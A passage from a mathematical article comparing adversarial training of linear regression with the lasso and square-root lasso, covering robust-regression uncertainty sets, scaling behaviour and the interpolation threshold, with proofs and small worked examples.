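where ‖xᵢ‖∞ is the largest absolute feature value of example i. A prediction β·xᵢ can be at most ‖β‖₁·‖xᵢ‖∞ in absolute value, so under this bound no prediction exceeds its output. The residuals are then positive, and the MAE equals the mean output ȳ whatever the coefficients are. The matching penalty becomes

λ = 2δ(ȳ + δ‖β‖₁)

The Diabetes data illustrate how restrictive the bound is. The scikit-learn documentation page *sklearn.datasets.load_diabetes* describes a version with centered and rescaled features, and an older scikit-learn page puts the features between −0.2 and 0.2 and the outputs between 25 and 346. With this scaling, the bound is guaranteed to hold when ‖β‖₁ is at most 25/0.2 = 125. Every prediction is then within 25 of zero, although the outputs span more than 300 units.

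The proposition also assumes a model that few analysts would use. With centered features and no constant term, the predictions average zero while all the outputs are positive. The model never overshoots because it doesn't fit the mean output. Its MAE is no better than always predicting zero would give, although its mean squared residual can be lower. Analysts normally center the outputs or add a constant term, which gives residuals of mixed signs. In the four-point example, where the outputs have mean zero, two residuals have the opposite sign to their output, and the match comes from the balanced arrangement of the features instead.

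### Symmetric features and large samples

Fortunately, Xᵀs does not have to be exactly zero. If it is small, the adversarial solution is still close to a lasso solution.

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that this happens in large samples when the features have mean zero and a symmetric distribution, so that x and −x are equally likely. Multiplying such a feature by 1 or −1 does not change its distribution, so the products sᵢxᵢⱼ should average to zero as the number of examples grows. Unlike Proposition 4, this argument does not require positive outputs or small coefficients.

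The argument relies on the signs being unrelated to the features, which is not quite true at the solution. Shrinking a positive coefficient leaves part of that feature's effect in the residuals, so examples with a high value of the feature are more likely to have a positive residual. As the sample grows, the average of sᵢxᵢⱼ therefore converges to a positive value instead of zero. The effect is slight at small radii, where there is little shrinkage.

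For Gaussian data, the comparison with the lasso holds at any radius for a different reason. If the features and the noise are Gaussian with mean zero, the residuals are Gaussian too, whatever the coefficients. The mean absolute value of a Gaussian variable with mean zero is always √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its root mean square. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) gives the resulting objective for an l2 budget. With the l1 norm in place of the l2 norm, it is

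RMSE² + 2δ·√(2/π)·RMSE·‖β‖₁ + δ²‖β‖₁²

where RMSE is the root mean squared residual. The coefficients now affect the objective only through the RMSE and the l1 norm, and an increase in either one makes it larger. Suppose some other coefficients had a lower RMSE and an l1 norm that was no larger. They would have a lower objective, so the original coefficients could not have been the solution. The solution therefore has the lowest possible RMSE for its l1 norm, which makes it a lasso solution.

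In this case Xᵀs is nonzero but proportional to Xᵀr, so the extra term in the adversarial equation changes the value of λ that matches δ but keeps the solution on the lasso's path. The result is exact only in the limit of infinitely many examples, since a finite sample of Gaussian residuals does not have exactly this ratio.

### The Diabetes paths

The Diabetes data provide a test on real measurements. In 2022, Ribeiro and colleagues published similar-looking curves for the lasso and adversarial training, but they plotted the lasso against 1/λ and adversarial training against 1/δ, so the same horizontal position did not mean the same thing in both plots.

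The 2023 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues plots both sets of coefficients against ‖β‖₁ instead. This comparison is more direct because it shows whether the two methods divide the same total weight among the features in the same way. The two sets of curves are nearly identical.

An appendix to the paper marks the part of the path where every prediction is no larger in absolute value than its output. This condition is looser than the bound in Proposition 4 but still sufficient for the proof. The paths remain extremely similar outside the marked part, where the proof no longer applies. Ribeiro and colleagues explain this similarity by the argument about symmetric features.

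The positive outputs probably also help. A residual is negative only when a prediction exceeds its output. A large negative prediction violates the condition used to mark the path but leaves the residual positive. With centered features and no constant term, the residuals average ȳ along the whole path, including the least-squares end, so a patient's residual must be more than ȳ below that average to be negative. Most signs can therefore stay positive well beyond the marked part, which keeps Xᵀs small whether or not the features are symmetric.

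This makes the Diabetes experiment a fairly easy test. With centered outputs, many residuals would be negative, and the match would depend on positive and negative products canceling. The data also has about 44 patients per feature, which is far from the overparameterized regime, where adversarial training can fit the data exactly at small nonzero radii and the MAE in the cross term falls to zero.

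### The same solutions at different settings

A plot against ‖β‖₁ does not show λ or δ, so matching paths show that the two methods pass through the same solutions, but not that they reach them at the same settings. The four-point example shows how the settings correspond. The MAE is 2 in every row of the table.

| δ | Coefficients | ‖β‖₁ | 2δ·MAE | Matching λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (2.77, 0.27) | 3.04 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
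| 0.2 | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.3 | (2.20, 0) | 2.20 | 1.2 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | (1.6, 0) | 1.6 | 2 | 2.8 |

The matching λ grows faster than δ. When δ increases from 0.1 to 0.5, a factor of 5, λ increases by a factor of about 6. The relation also depends on the data. If the outputs become ten times larger, for example because of a change of units, then the residuals, the coefficients and the matching λ at a given δ also become ten times larger.

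The formula λ = 2δ(MAE + δ‖β‖₁) can't convert a radius into a penalty before training, because it contains the MAE and the l1 norm of the trained model. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the conversion has no closed formula, even under the conditions of Proposition 4. Under those conditions the MAE is known to be ȳ, but finding the l1 norm still requires solving the training problem. An analyst who has found a good λ for the lasso therefore can't calculate the corresponding δ from λ alone.

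When Xᵀs is not zero, the formula can also give the wrong λ even when the adversarial solution is still on the lasso's path. In the four-point example at δ = 0.8, the solution is about (0.95, 0). The fourth residual is now negative, and both entries of Xᵀs are 2. The formula gives λ ≈ 4.86, but the lasso reaches these coefficients at λ ≈ 4.10.

Adversarial training can also skip some lasso solutions. In this example, the first coefficient jumps from 0.5 to zero as δ passes 1. With the lasso, it takes every value in between as λ rises from 5 to 6, and no δ reproduces those values. A plot of coefficients against ‖β‖₁ can hide this gap if it joins the neighboring points with a line.

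### The term that breaks the match

The whole difference between the two optimality equations is the term

(δ‖β‖₁/n)·Xᵀs

The lasso's penalty has a fixed weight, whereas the cross term in adversarial training also shrinks when the coefficients give a lower MAE. The slope of the MAE therefore adds a further push on the coefficients, moving some up and others down.

For feature j, the size of this term has to be compared with δ(MAE + δ‖β‖₁), the size of the penalty's pull. Both contain a factor of δ, which cancels. The comparison is therefore between

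‖β‖₁·|(1/n)·Σsᵢxᵢⱼ| and MAE + δ‖β‖₁

A smaller radius reduces the shrinkage and brings both methods closer to least squares, but they may still shrink the coefficients in different proportions. A smaller radius therefore does not by itself make the extra term less important. The extra term matters most when the coefficients are large compared with the residuals and the products sᵢxᵢⱼ do not cancel.

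With few examples, chance often keeps the products from cancelling. For a feature with mean zero and unit variance, the average of n such products is typically around 1/√n, which is about 0.2 for 25 examples and 0.02 for 2,500. If ‖β‖₁ is five times the MAE, the extra term is about as large as the MAE in the small dataset and a tenth of it in the large one. With many features, some of the averages will be well above the typical size.

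Skewed features make the problem worse, because a few examples with extreme values contribute most of the sum. Least squares balances the residuals of those examples but not their signs, since one large positive residual can offset three small negative ones.

For instance, consider a dataset with 40 examples and two features:

- The first feature is skewed. It equals 2 on eight examples and −0.5 on the other 32.
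- The second feature is 1 on half of each group and −1 on the other half.
- The least-squares coefficients are (4, 1).
- In the group of 32, half of the least-squares residuals are 2 and half are −2, for each value of the second feature.
- In the group of eight, one residual is 3 and three are −1, for each value of the second feature.

Both features have mean zero and mean square 1, and they are uncorrelated, so the lasso subtracts the same amount from both coefficients until one reaches zero. The residuals in the group of eight add up to zero, but their signs add up to −4. The average of sᵢxᵢⱼ is 2 × (−4)/40 = −0.2 for the first feature and zero for the second.

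At δ = 0.1, adversarial training gives coefficients of about (3.68, 0.77), reducing the first by 0.32 and the second by 0.23. No value of λ makes the lasso shrink them by these amounts. The extra shrinkage of the first coefficient reduces six of the eight absolute residuals in the small group and increases the other two, which lowers the MAE.

Whether more data would remove the difference depends on what causes the difference. When the radius is proportional to 1/√n, the large-sample theory in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation* has the same form as the lasso's, plus a term proportional to ‖β\*‖₁·K. Here β\* is the vector of true coefficients. For the squared loss, K is −2 times the expected product of the feature values and the sign of the noise.

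If the noise is independent of the features and the features have mean zero, K is zero. Chance imbalances then fade as the sample grows, even if the features are skewed. But if the noise is skewed only among examples with a high value of some feature, as the residuals are in the 40-example dataset, K is not zero, and the two methods shrink the coefficients differently even with unlimited data.

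## The case for reading it as robust regression, close to the square-root lasso

The lasso penalty that matches a given radius δ depends on the fitted model and on the units of the output, which makes the two hard to compare. The square-root lasso is easier to compare because its penalty is on the same scale as δ. Adversarial training and the square-root lasso both solve a robust regression problem in which an adversary disturbs the whole table of features, and they differ only in how they limit the disturbance.

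### Disturbing the whole table

Let Δ now be a table of the same shape as X, with one change for each feature of each example. The original residuals are r = y − Xβ, and the disturbance turns them into r − Δβ. Robust regression solves

minimize over β: max over Δ in U of ‖r − Δβ‖₂

where ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. The uncertainty set U contains every disturbance that the analyst wants to guard against, and its shape determines the penalty.

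El Ghaoui and Lebret studied an early version in 1997. They let the adversary change any entry of the table, as long as the squares of all the changes added up to at most c². The worst case is then ‖r‖₂ + c‖β‖₂. The l2 norm in the second term shrinks the coefficients without setting individual ones to zero.

### A separate budget for each feature

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, gave each feature its own budget instead. Column j of Δ, written dⱼ, lists the changes to feature j across all n examples, and its length ‖dⱼ‖₂ may be at most c. They proved that the worst case is exactly

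‖r‖₂ + c‖β‖₁

The proof has two steps. First, the disturbed residuals are r − Σβⱼdⱼ, so the triangle inequality gives

‖r − Σβⱼdⱼ‖₂ ≤ ‖r‖₂ + Σ|βⱼ|·‖dⱼ‖₂ ≤ ‖r‖₂ + c‖β‖₁

Second, the adversary can reach this bound. Let u = r/‖r‖₂ be the vector of length 1 that points in the same direction as the residuals, and choose dⱼ = −c·sign(βⱼ)·u. Each column then contributes c|βⱼ|u, and the disturbed residuals are (‖r‖₂ + c‖β‖₁)u, whose length equals the bound. (If the residuals are all zero, any u of length 1 works.)

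Dividing by √n turns ‖r‖₂ into the RMSE and gives

RMSE + λ‖β‖₁, with λ = c/√n

This is the square-root lasso. The factor √n appears because a column has length √n·λ when every entry in it changes by λ.

Xu and colleagues call their result the lasso, on the grounds that the two problems "coincide up to a change of the regularization coefficient". The name "square-root lasso" comes from Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang (2010), in *Square-Root Lasso*. For any cap on the l1 norm, the coefficients with the lowest RMSE also have the lowest mean squared residual. Both methods therefore trace the same path of solutions, but they reach a given solution at different penalties. The slope of RMSE² is 2·RMSE times the slope of the RMSE, so the conversion is

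lasso penalty = 2·RMSE × square-root lasso penalty

In the four-point example, the lasso reaches (2.5, 0) at λ = 1. The residuals there are (3, −2, −2, 1), and the RMSE is √4.5, or about 2.12. The square-root lasso therefore reaches the same coefficients at λ = 1/(2 × 2.12), or about 0.236.

This conversion matters for tuning because noisier data have a larger RMSE. The lasso then needs a larger penalty to have the same effect, but the square-root lasso can keep the same one. *Support recovery and sup-norm convergence rates for sparse pivotal estimation* (2020) demonstrates this using 10,000 features and 864 examples from a climate dataset. The outputs were generated from 20 nonzero coefficients, plus Gaussian noise of varying strength. The lasso penalty that predicted best on held-out data grew linearly with the noise, while the best square-root lasso penalty did not depend on it. Belloni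 and colleagues designed the square-root lasso so that an analyst could set the penalty without knowing the noise level, and adversarial training shares this property.

### A separate budget for each example

Adversarial training limits the rows of Δ instead of the columns. Row i lists the changes to example i, and an l-infinity budget limits the size of each change to δ. Since this holds for every row, the uncertainty set is a box in which every entry of the table can move by up to δ.

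The squared length of the disturbed residuals is Σ(rᵢ − β·Δᵢ)², where Δᵢ is row i of the disturbance. Each row affects only one term of the sum, so the adversary can maximize the terms one at a time. The maximum is Σ(|rᵢ| + δ‖β‖₁)², which is n times the adversarial training objective. Taking a square root and dividing by a constant does not change which coefficients are best, so robust regression over the box has the same solutions as adversarial training. Ribeiro and colleagues used this argument in 2022 to connect adversarial training with the square-root lasso.

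Xu and colleagues observed that earlier robust formulations, including those that perturbed each row separately, did not give sparse solutions. This was due to the uncertainty sets used at the time. A row budget does produce zero coefficients when it limits each entry of the row separately.

### How the adversary spends its budget

Setting λ = δ gives the two sets the same radius, so they can be compared. The column budget then requires the root mean square of the changes to each feature, taken over the examples, to be at most δ, while the box requires every single change to be at most δ. Any disturbance in the box also satisfies the column budget, but the reverse is not true, because the column budget lets the adversary change a feature by more than δ on some examples if it changes it by less on others. With 100 examples and δ = 0.1, it could change a feature by 1 on one example and leave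 the other 99 unchanged.

Under the squared loss, an adversary gains more from increasing large residuals than small ones. Raising a residual of 3 by a tiny ε adds about 6ε to the sum of squares, while raising a residual of 1 adds about 2ε. The proof above shows that the best allocation is proportional to the residuals, with the adversary changing each feature of example i by δ|rᵢ|/RMSE. An adversary confined to the box can't transfer budget from examples with small residuals to those with large ones, so it uses the full δ on every example.

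The table shows both attacks on the coefficients (2.5, 0) in the four-point example, with a radius of 0.2.

| Example | Residual | Change per feature, box | New absolute residual, box | Change per feature, column budget | New absolute residual, column budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 3.71 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.19 | 2.47 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.19 | 2.47 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.09 | 1.24 |

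The column budget does more damage, raising the mean squared residual from 4.5 to 6.87, compared with 6.75 for the box.

The more realistic budget depends on how the errors in the features arise. If every reading from an instrument is sure to be within 0.2 of the true value, the box describes the errors well. If only the typical error is known and an occasional reading may be far off, a column budget fits better.

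The two methods are also the ends of a continuous family. In distributionally robust regression, the adversary moves the distribution of the data, and a Wasserstein distance limits how far. A distance of order 2 caps the root mean square of the distances moved, and one of order ∞ caps the largest. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) identifies the square-root lasso with order 2 and adversarial training with order ∞, and studies the orders in between. Orders below 2 don't work with the squared loss because the worst-case loss is infinite; *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) notes that order 2 gives the largest set for which it is finite. If the limit applied to the average distance (order 1), for example, the adversary could make the average squared loss arbitrarily large by moving a tiny fraction of the data extremely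 far.

### MAE against RMSE

Squaring the square-root lasso objective makes the two methods easy to compare:

- Adversarial training: RMSE² + 2δ‖β‖₁·MAE + δ²‖β‖₁²
- Square-root lasso: RMSE² + 2λ‖β‖₁·RMSE + λ²‖β‖₁²

With λ = δ, they differ only in the middle term, where adversarial training has the MAE and the square-root lasso has the RMSE. The MAE is never larger than the RMSE, which again shows that the box does less damage. For the residuals (3, −2, −2, 1), the MAE is 2 and the RMSE is about 2.12, a ratio of 0.94. For Gaussian residuals the ratio is about 0.80, and a few very large residuals can push it much lower. If only one of n residuals is nonzero, the ratio is 1/√n.

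Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, used these extremes to place adversarial training between two square-root lassos. In the scaling used here, their bounds are

RMSE + (δ/√n)‖β‖₁ ≤ √(adversarial objective) ≤ RMSE + δ‖β‖₁

They point out that the gap between the bounds can be large when there are many examples. However, the objective comes close to the lower bound only if one residual is much larger than all the others. They also show that when the residuals are large compared with δ‖β‖₁, the adversary raises the RMSE by about δ‖β‖₁·MAE/RMSE. For Gaussian residuals, this increase is about 80% of the upper bound's penalty, however many examples there are.

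The two objectives take the same value when all the residuals have the same size. This follows from Minkowski's inequality, which is the triangle inequality for these norms. Let a be the list of absolute residuals, and let b be a list of n copies of δ‖β‖₁. Then

‖a + b‖₂ ≤ ‖a‖₂ + ‖b‖₂

Dividing by √n gives the square root of the adversarial objective on the left and RMSE + δ‖β‖₁ on the right. The two sides are equal only if one list is a non-negative multiple of the other. The entries of b are all the same, so the absolute residuals must be too, unless the coefficients are all zero. In the four-point example, the least-squares residuals are (2, −2, −2, 2), and both objectives equal (2 + 0.7)² = 7.29 at a radius of 0.2. They differ once the coefficients move away from least squares.

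Equal or similar objective values do not guarantee equal coefficients, and the weaker adversary does not always cause less shrinkage. At a radius of 0.2, adversarial training gives (2.5, 0), whereas the square-root lasso gives about (2.58, 0.08) and so keeps the second feature. Shrinking the coefficients raises the RMSE, which makes the square-root lasso's column-budget adversary more damaging and further discourages shrinkage. Adversarial training lacks this extra effect here because the MAE stays at 2.

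### How closely the settings correspond

Adversarial training and the square-root lasso give different solutions at the same radius, but the square-root lasso needs only a slightly different radius to match the adversarial solution. The table lists the penalties at which the square-root lasso reproduces the adversarial solutions in the four-point example.

| δ | Adversarial solution | Square-root lasso penalty |
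|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (2.77, 0.27) | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | (2.5, 0) | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | (2.20, 0) | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | (1.6, 0) | 0.56 |

The square-root lasso penalty is between 1.1 and 1.2 times δ in every row.

For Gaussian data with unlimited examples, one can work out how far apart the settings can be. The ratio κ = MAE/RMSE is then about 0.80 for any coefficients, and adversarial training stays on the lasso's path. At the square-root lasso solution for a penalty λ, allowing a slightly larger l1 norm lowers the best achievable RMSE at the rate λ. Substituting this rate into the adversarial objective and setting the total change to zero gives the matching penalty:

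λ = δ·(κ·RMSE + δ‖β‖₁) / (RMSE + κ·δ‖β‖₁)

The matching penalty λ is close to κδ, or 0.80δ, when the RMSE is much larger than δ‖β‖₁, and close to δ/κ, or 1.25δ, when the RMSE is much smaller. It always lies between these values, whatever the noise level and the true coefficients. The ordinary lasso has no comparable range, because its matching penalty grows in proportion to the outputs.

The correspondence can still fail on data that are not Gaussian. In the 40-example dataset with a skewed feature, the adversarial solution is not on the lasso's path, so the square-root lasso cannot reproduce it either. In robust regression terms, the column budget leads to minimizing the RMSE plus a penalty, while with the box the MAE also affects the solution, and on skewed data the RMSE and MAE favor different coefficients.

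### With absolute loss, the analogy is exact

The gap between the budgets comes from the squared loss, under which the adversary gains more by increasing residuals that are already large. Under the absolute loss, raising any residual by ε adds ε to the total, so it does not matter where the adversary uses its budget.

By the closed form, the worst-case mean absolute residual over the box is MAE + δ‖β‖₁. Bertsimas and Copenhaver include this among the cases where robust regression is exactly a loss plus a penalty. Suppose instead that the adversary has a budget for each feature, so that the absolute changes to that feature can add up to at most nδ. Xu and colleagues extend their theorem to any norm, provided that the same norm measures the residuals and the columns. For the sum of absolute values, the worst case is Σ|rᵢ| + nδ‖β‖₁. Dividing by n gives the same objective as before, so the two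 budgets are interchangeable for this loss. The resulting method is the least absolute deviation lasso, which *Robust Instance-Optimal Recovery of Sparse Signals at Unknown Noise Levels* (2020) describes as the square-root lasso with an l1 norm in place of the l2 norm on the residuals.

Adversarial training with the squared loss is closely related to this method. Rearranging its objective gives

(MAE + δ‖β‖₁)² + (RMSE² − MAE²)

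The first part is the square of the least absolute deviation lasso's objective. The second is the variance of the absolute residuals, which is zero when they are all the same size. In the four-point example at δ = 0.2, the two parts are 6.25 and 0.5, which add up to 6.75.

When the residuals are small compared with δ‖β‖₁, the variance hardly matters and adversarial training behaves like the least absolute deviation lasso. When they are large, it behaves more like the square-root lasso, with δ·MAE/RMSE as the penalty. The weights in the zero condition likewise shift from nearly equal across examples to nearly proportional to the residuals.

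### Why the adversary can remove a feature

Robust regression also explains the zeros differently. Xu and colleagues prove that, with column budgets, a feature can be left out of the model if some permitted disturbance makes it irrelevant. The part of column j that points along the residuals has length |Σrᵢxᵢⱼ|/‖r‖₂. If this is at most c, the adversary can remove that part, and the rest of the feature cannot help reduce the residuals.

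This length for the second feature is 2/√18, or about 0.47, at the coefficients (2.5, 0). The square-root lasso penalty of 0.236 corresponds to a column budget of √4 × 0.236, also about 0.47, so the adversary has just enough budget to make the feature useless.

The box works similarly, with the worst-case residuals in place of the original ones. At δ = 0.2, these are (3.5, −2.5, −2.5, 1.5). The adversary can change the second feature from (1, −1, 1, −1) to (0.8, −0.8, 1.2, −1.2) by moving each value 0.2 against the sign of the residual. Multiplying the new values by the worst-case residuals gives 2.8, 2, −3 and −1.8, which sum to zero. With a smaller radius, the sum would stay positive and the feature would still help.

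### Rescaling the outputs

Suppose an analyst multiplies every output by 10, for example by recording lengths in millimetres instead of centimetres. If the coefficients are also multiplied by 10, every residual and δ‖β‖₁ become ten times larger, so the adversarial objective becomes 100 times larger. This holds for every choice of coefficients, so the best coefficients are ten times the old ones, and the same features have zero coefficients. The square-root lasso behaves the same way at a fixed λ, except that its objective grows by a factor of 10.

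With λ fixed, the lasso solution does not scale with the outputs. Multiplying the outputs and coefficients by 10 increases the loss by a factor of 100 but the penalty by only 10, so the penalty becomes relatively weaker. In the four-point example, the new least-squares coefficients are (30, 5). At λ = 1, the lasso subtracts 0.5 from each and returns (29.5, 4.5), although it had dropped the second feature before the change of units. Getting (25, 0), which adversarial training gives at the original δ = 0.2, would require raising λ to 10. If the outputs were divided by 10, the lasso would set both coefficients to zero at λ = 1.

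The threshold, the smallest setting at which all the coefficients are zero, follows the same pattern. The scale of the outputs cancels in the thresholds for adversarial training, ‖Xᵀy‖∞/‖y‖₁, and the square-root lasso, ‖Xᵀy‖∞/(√n·‖y‖₂). In the four-point example, multiplying the outputs by ten leaves the square-root lasso's threshold at about 0.82 but raises the lasso's from 6 to 60.

A lasso with a data-dependent penalty can match this behavior, because the MAE in its penalty also grows by a factor of 10, but the analyst has to recompute that penalty from the fitted model. Robust regression explains the result more directly, because δ measures a change in the features. It therefore has the features' units, and there is no reason to adjust it when the output's units change.

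## Small perturbations: exact fit at non-zero radii

When features outnumber examples, a linear model can usually fit the training data exactly. The lasso approaches an exact fit only as λ goes to zero, while adversarial training achieves one at every radius up to some positive threshold. This is the clearest difference between the two methods, and the best evidence that adversarial training is not a squared loss plus a separate penalty.

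### A single training example

Suppose the data is one example with features (2, 1) and output 2. The exact fits include (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0.8, 0.4). The one with the smallest l1 norm is (1, 0), because a unit of weight on the first feature moves the prediction twice as far as a unit on the second. For the same reason, neither method gives the second feature any weight. That leaves β₁, which lies between 0 and 1, and the two objectives are

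- Adversarial training: (2 − 2β₁ + δβ₁)²
- Lasso: (2 − 2β₁)² + λβ₁

In the first, raising β₁ from 0 to 1 changes the worst-case residual at the constant rate δ − 2. For every δ below 2, the worst-case residual falls until the fit is exact at β₁ = 1 and then rises, so the solution is (1, 0). If δ is above 2, any increase in β₁ raises the worst-case residual, so the solution is (0, 0). If δ is exactly 2, all values of β₁ from 0 to 1 are equally good.

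For the lasso, setting the slope to zero gives β₁ = 1 − λ/8. The coefficient falls steadily as λ grows and reaches zero at λ = 8.

| δ or λ | Adversarial training | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | (0.94, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.88, 0) |
| 1.9 | (1, 0) | (0.76, 0) |
| 2.1 | (0, 0) | (0.74, 0) |
| 8 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

### Why the residuals stay at zero

If a linear model fits any number of examples exactly, letting one residual grow to a tiny ε usually allows the l1 norm to shrink, say by cε.

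For the lasso, the mean squared residual rises by ε²/n and the penalty falls by λcε. For any positive λ, the fall is larger than the rise when ε is small enough, so the lasso never fits the data exactly (unless all the outputs are zero).

In adversarial training, the objective also contains the cross term 2δ‖β‖₁·MAE. Because |r| has a kink at zero, a new residual of size ε raises this term by about 2δ‖β‖₁·ε/n, which is proportional to ε rather than ε². Shrinking the norm by cε lowers the term δ²‖β‖₁² by about 2δ²‖β‖₁·cε. If δc ≤ 1/n, the increase is at least as large as the decrease, so the residual stays at zero.

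Like the lasso, adversarial training has a kink where a coefficient is zero. It also has this second kink where a residual is zero, so it favors exact zeros in both coefficients and residuals. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* notes that both kinds of zero occur often in practice. They cause trouble for the paper's regression solver, which repeatedly fits a weighted ridge regression. The weights grow without limit as a residual or a coefficient approaches zero, so the solver adds a tiny constant to keep them finite.

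### The threshold

With many examples, the saving c depends on which residual grows. Ribeiro and colleagues proved in 2023 that solving a second optimization problem, called the dual, gives the largest possible saving.

Assume that p > n and that no example's features are a linear combination of the others'. An exact fit then exists whatever the outputs are. Let β̂ be the minimum-l1-norm interpolator, which signal-processing researchers call the basis pursuit solution. The dual problem assigns a number αᵢ to each example:

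maximize Σαᵢyᵢ subject to |Σᵢαᵢxᵢⱼ| ≤ 1 for every feature j

Let α̂ be its solution, or, if there are several, the one whose largest absolute entry is smallest. Define the interpolation threshold as

δ̄ = 1 / (n‖α̂‖∞)

where ‖α̂‖∞ is that largest absolute entry. The theorem states that β̂ minimizes the adversarial training objective if and only if 0 < δ ≤ δ̄. (At δ = 0 all exact fits tie, so even a minute radius is enough to single out the one with the smallest l1 norm.)

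The number α̂ᵢ is the rate at which the minimum l1 norm grows as yᵢ increases. Its absolute value is therefore c, the reduction in the l1 norm per unit of residual when a small residual is left on example i. The example with the largest c sets the threshold.

The proof begins with a fact about the dual. For any α that satisfies the constraints and any β that fits the data exactly,

Σαᵢyᵢ = Σⱼβⱼ(Σᵢαᵢxᵢⱼ) ≤ ‖β‖₁

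Every permitted α thus gives a lower bound on the l1 norm of every exact fit. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the largest of these bounds equals the smallest l1 norm among exact fits, so Σα̂ᵢyᵢ = ‖β̂‖₁.

**If δ ≤ δ̄, then β̂ is optimal.** Take any coefficients β, with residuals r. Since yᵢ = β·xᵢ + rᵢ,

‖β̂‖₁ = Σα̂ᵢ(β·xᵢ) + Σα̂ᵢrᵢ ≤ ‖β‖₁ + ‖α̂‖∞·Σ|rᵢ| = ‖β‖₁ + MAE/δ̄

In other words, leaving residuals can reduce the l1 norm by at most MAE/δ̄. Multiplying by δ, which is no larger than δ̄, gives

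δ‖β̂‖₁ ≤ MAE + δ‖β‖₁

The square of the left side is the adversarial objective at β̂, where all residuals are zero. The square of the right side is at most the objective at β, which also includes the variance of the absolute residuals. So no β has a lower objective than β̂. If δ is strictly below δ̄, any β with a nonzero residual has a strictly higher objective, so every solution is an exact fit.

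**If β̂ is optimal, then δ ≤ δ̄.** All residuals at β̂ are zero, so each sign sᵢ in the optimality conditions can be any number from −1 to 1. The worst-case residuals all equal δ‖β̂‖₁ and cancel, which leaves

Σᵢsᵢxᵢⱼ = nδwⱼ for every j

where wⱼ is the sign of β̂ⱼ, or any number from −1 to 1 if β̂ⱼ is zero. Now set αᵢ = sᵢ/(nδ). This α satisfies the dual constraints, and Σαᵢyᵢ = Σwⱼβ̂ⱼ = ‖β̂‖₁, so it solves the dual. No entry of it exceeds 1/(nδ) in absolute value. Hence ‖α̂‖∞ ≤ 1/(nδ), which is the same as δ ≤ δ̄.

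Ribeiro and colleagues use this second calculation, stated with subgradients, to prove both directions of their theorem, which also covers other norms. For l2 budgets up to a threshold, adversarial training returns the exact fit with the smallest l2 norm, whereas ridge regression reaches it only in the limit as its penalty goes to zero.

In the one-example case, the dual constraints are |2α| ≤ 1 and |α| ≤ 1. The solution is α̂ = 1/2, so δ̄ = 1/(1 × 1/2) = 2, as before.

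### Just above the threshold

With one example, the whole model collapses as soon as δ passes δ̄. With more examples, the exact fit can break down one residual at a time. Consider this dataset:

- Example 1 has features (2, 0, 0.5) and output 2.
- Example 2 has features (0, 1, 0.5) and output 1.

The minimum-l1-norm interpolator is (1, 1, 0), and the dual solution is α̂ = (0.5, 1). The second example is harder to fit because its main feature is weaker. The threshold is δ̄ = 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5.

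At δ = 0.6, the adversarial solution is about (1, 0.54, 0). The first residual is still exactly zero and the second is about 0.46. The lasso reaches the same second coefficient at λ ≈ 0.46, but its solution there is (0.88, 0.54, 0), with residuals of 0.23 and 0.46. In this dataset the lasso reduces both coefficients as soon as λ is positive, so it never returns the adversarial solution.

The coefficients in this example change continuously as δ passes 0.5. The transition is abrupt in the sense that the training error is exactly zero on one side and positive on the other.

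### How large the threshold is

Finding δ̄ requires solving the dual, but Ribeiro and colleagues also give bounds that depend only on the features:

σₙ/√p ≤ nδ̄ ≤ √p·σ₁

Here σ₁ and σₙ are the largest and smallest singular values of X. The value of σₙ is close to zero when one example's features are nearly a linear combination of the others'. Fitting such examples exactly can require very large coefficients, so it makes sense that δ̄ can then be tiny.

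The 2022 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a simpler threshold, the smallest nonzero absolute entry of X. This value can be much too large, although in their simulations the exact fit often survived at larger radii, which suggested that it was too low. Suppose the data are two examples with features (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1.01, 1) and outputs 1 and −1. The smallest entry is 1, so by this threshold adversarial training at δ = 0.5 should fit the data exactly. But the two examples differ by only 0.01 in one feature, so an exact fit needs an l1 norm of at least 401. Its worst-case loss at δ = 0.5 would be about 40,000, while setting all coefficients to zero gives a loss of 1. The correct threshold is 1/402, or about 0.0025, and the singular-value bound guarantees about 0.0017.

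### Can a loss plus a penalty do this?

No fixed convex penalty added to the squared loss can reproduce these solutions. Suppose one did at δ = 1, and consider again the single example with features (2, 1). If the output is 2t, adversarial training returns the exact fit (t, 0). The squared loss has zero slope at an exact fit, so the penalty must also be minimized at (t, 0). This holds for every t, so the penalty has the same value at every point (t, 0).

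If the features are instead (0.5, 0.25) and the output is 1, the threshold is 0.5, so adversarial training at δ = 1 returns (0, 0). But (2, 0) fits this example exactly and has the same penalty as (0, 0), so the supposed objective would be lower at (2, 0). This contradiction shows that no such penalty exists.

The data-dependent penalty used earlier, λ = 2δ(MAE + δ‖β‖₁), does not make the lasso match adversarial training here, because the formula assumes that no residual is zero. In the first one-example case at δ = 1, it gives λ = 2, at which the lasso returns (0.75, 0) rather than (1, 0).

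The argument depends on the loss being smooth at zero residual, and some losses are not. The square-root lasso uses the RMSE, which has a kink where all the residuals are zero. The same calculation shows that the square-root lasso returns the minimum-l1-norm interpolator for every penalty up to 1/(√n‖α̂‖₂), which is never below δ̄. In the two-example dataset, this threshold is about 0.63, compared with 0.5 for adversarial training. The least absolute deviation lasso, with objective MAE + δ‖β‖₁, has exactly the threshold δ̄, since the first half of the proof compares only these two terms.

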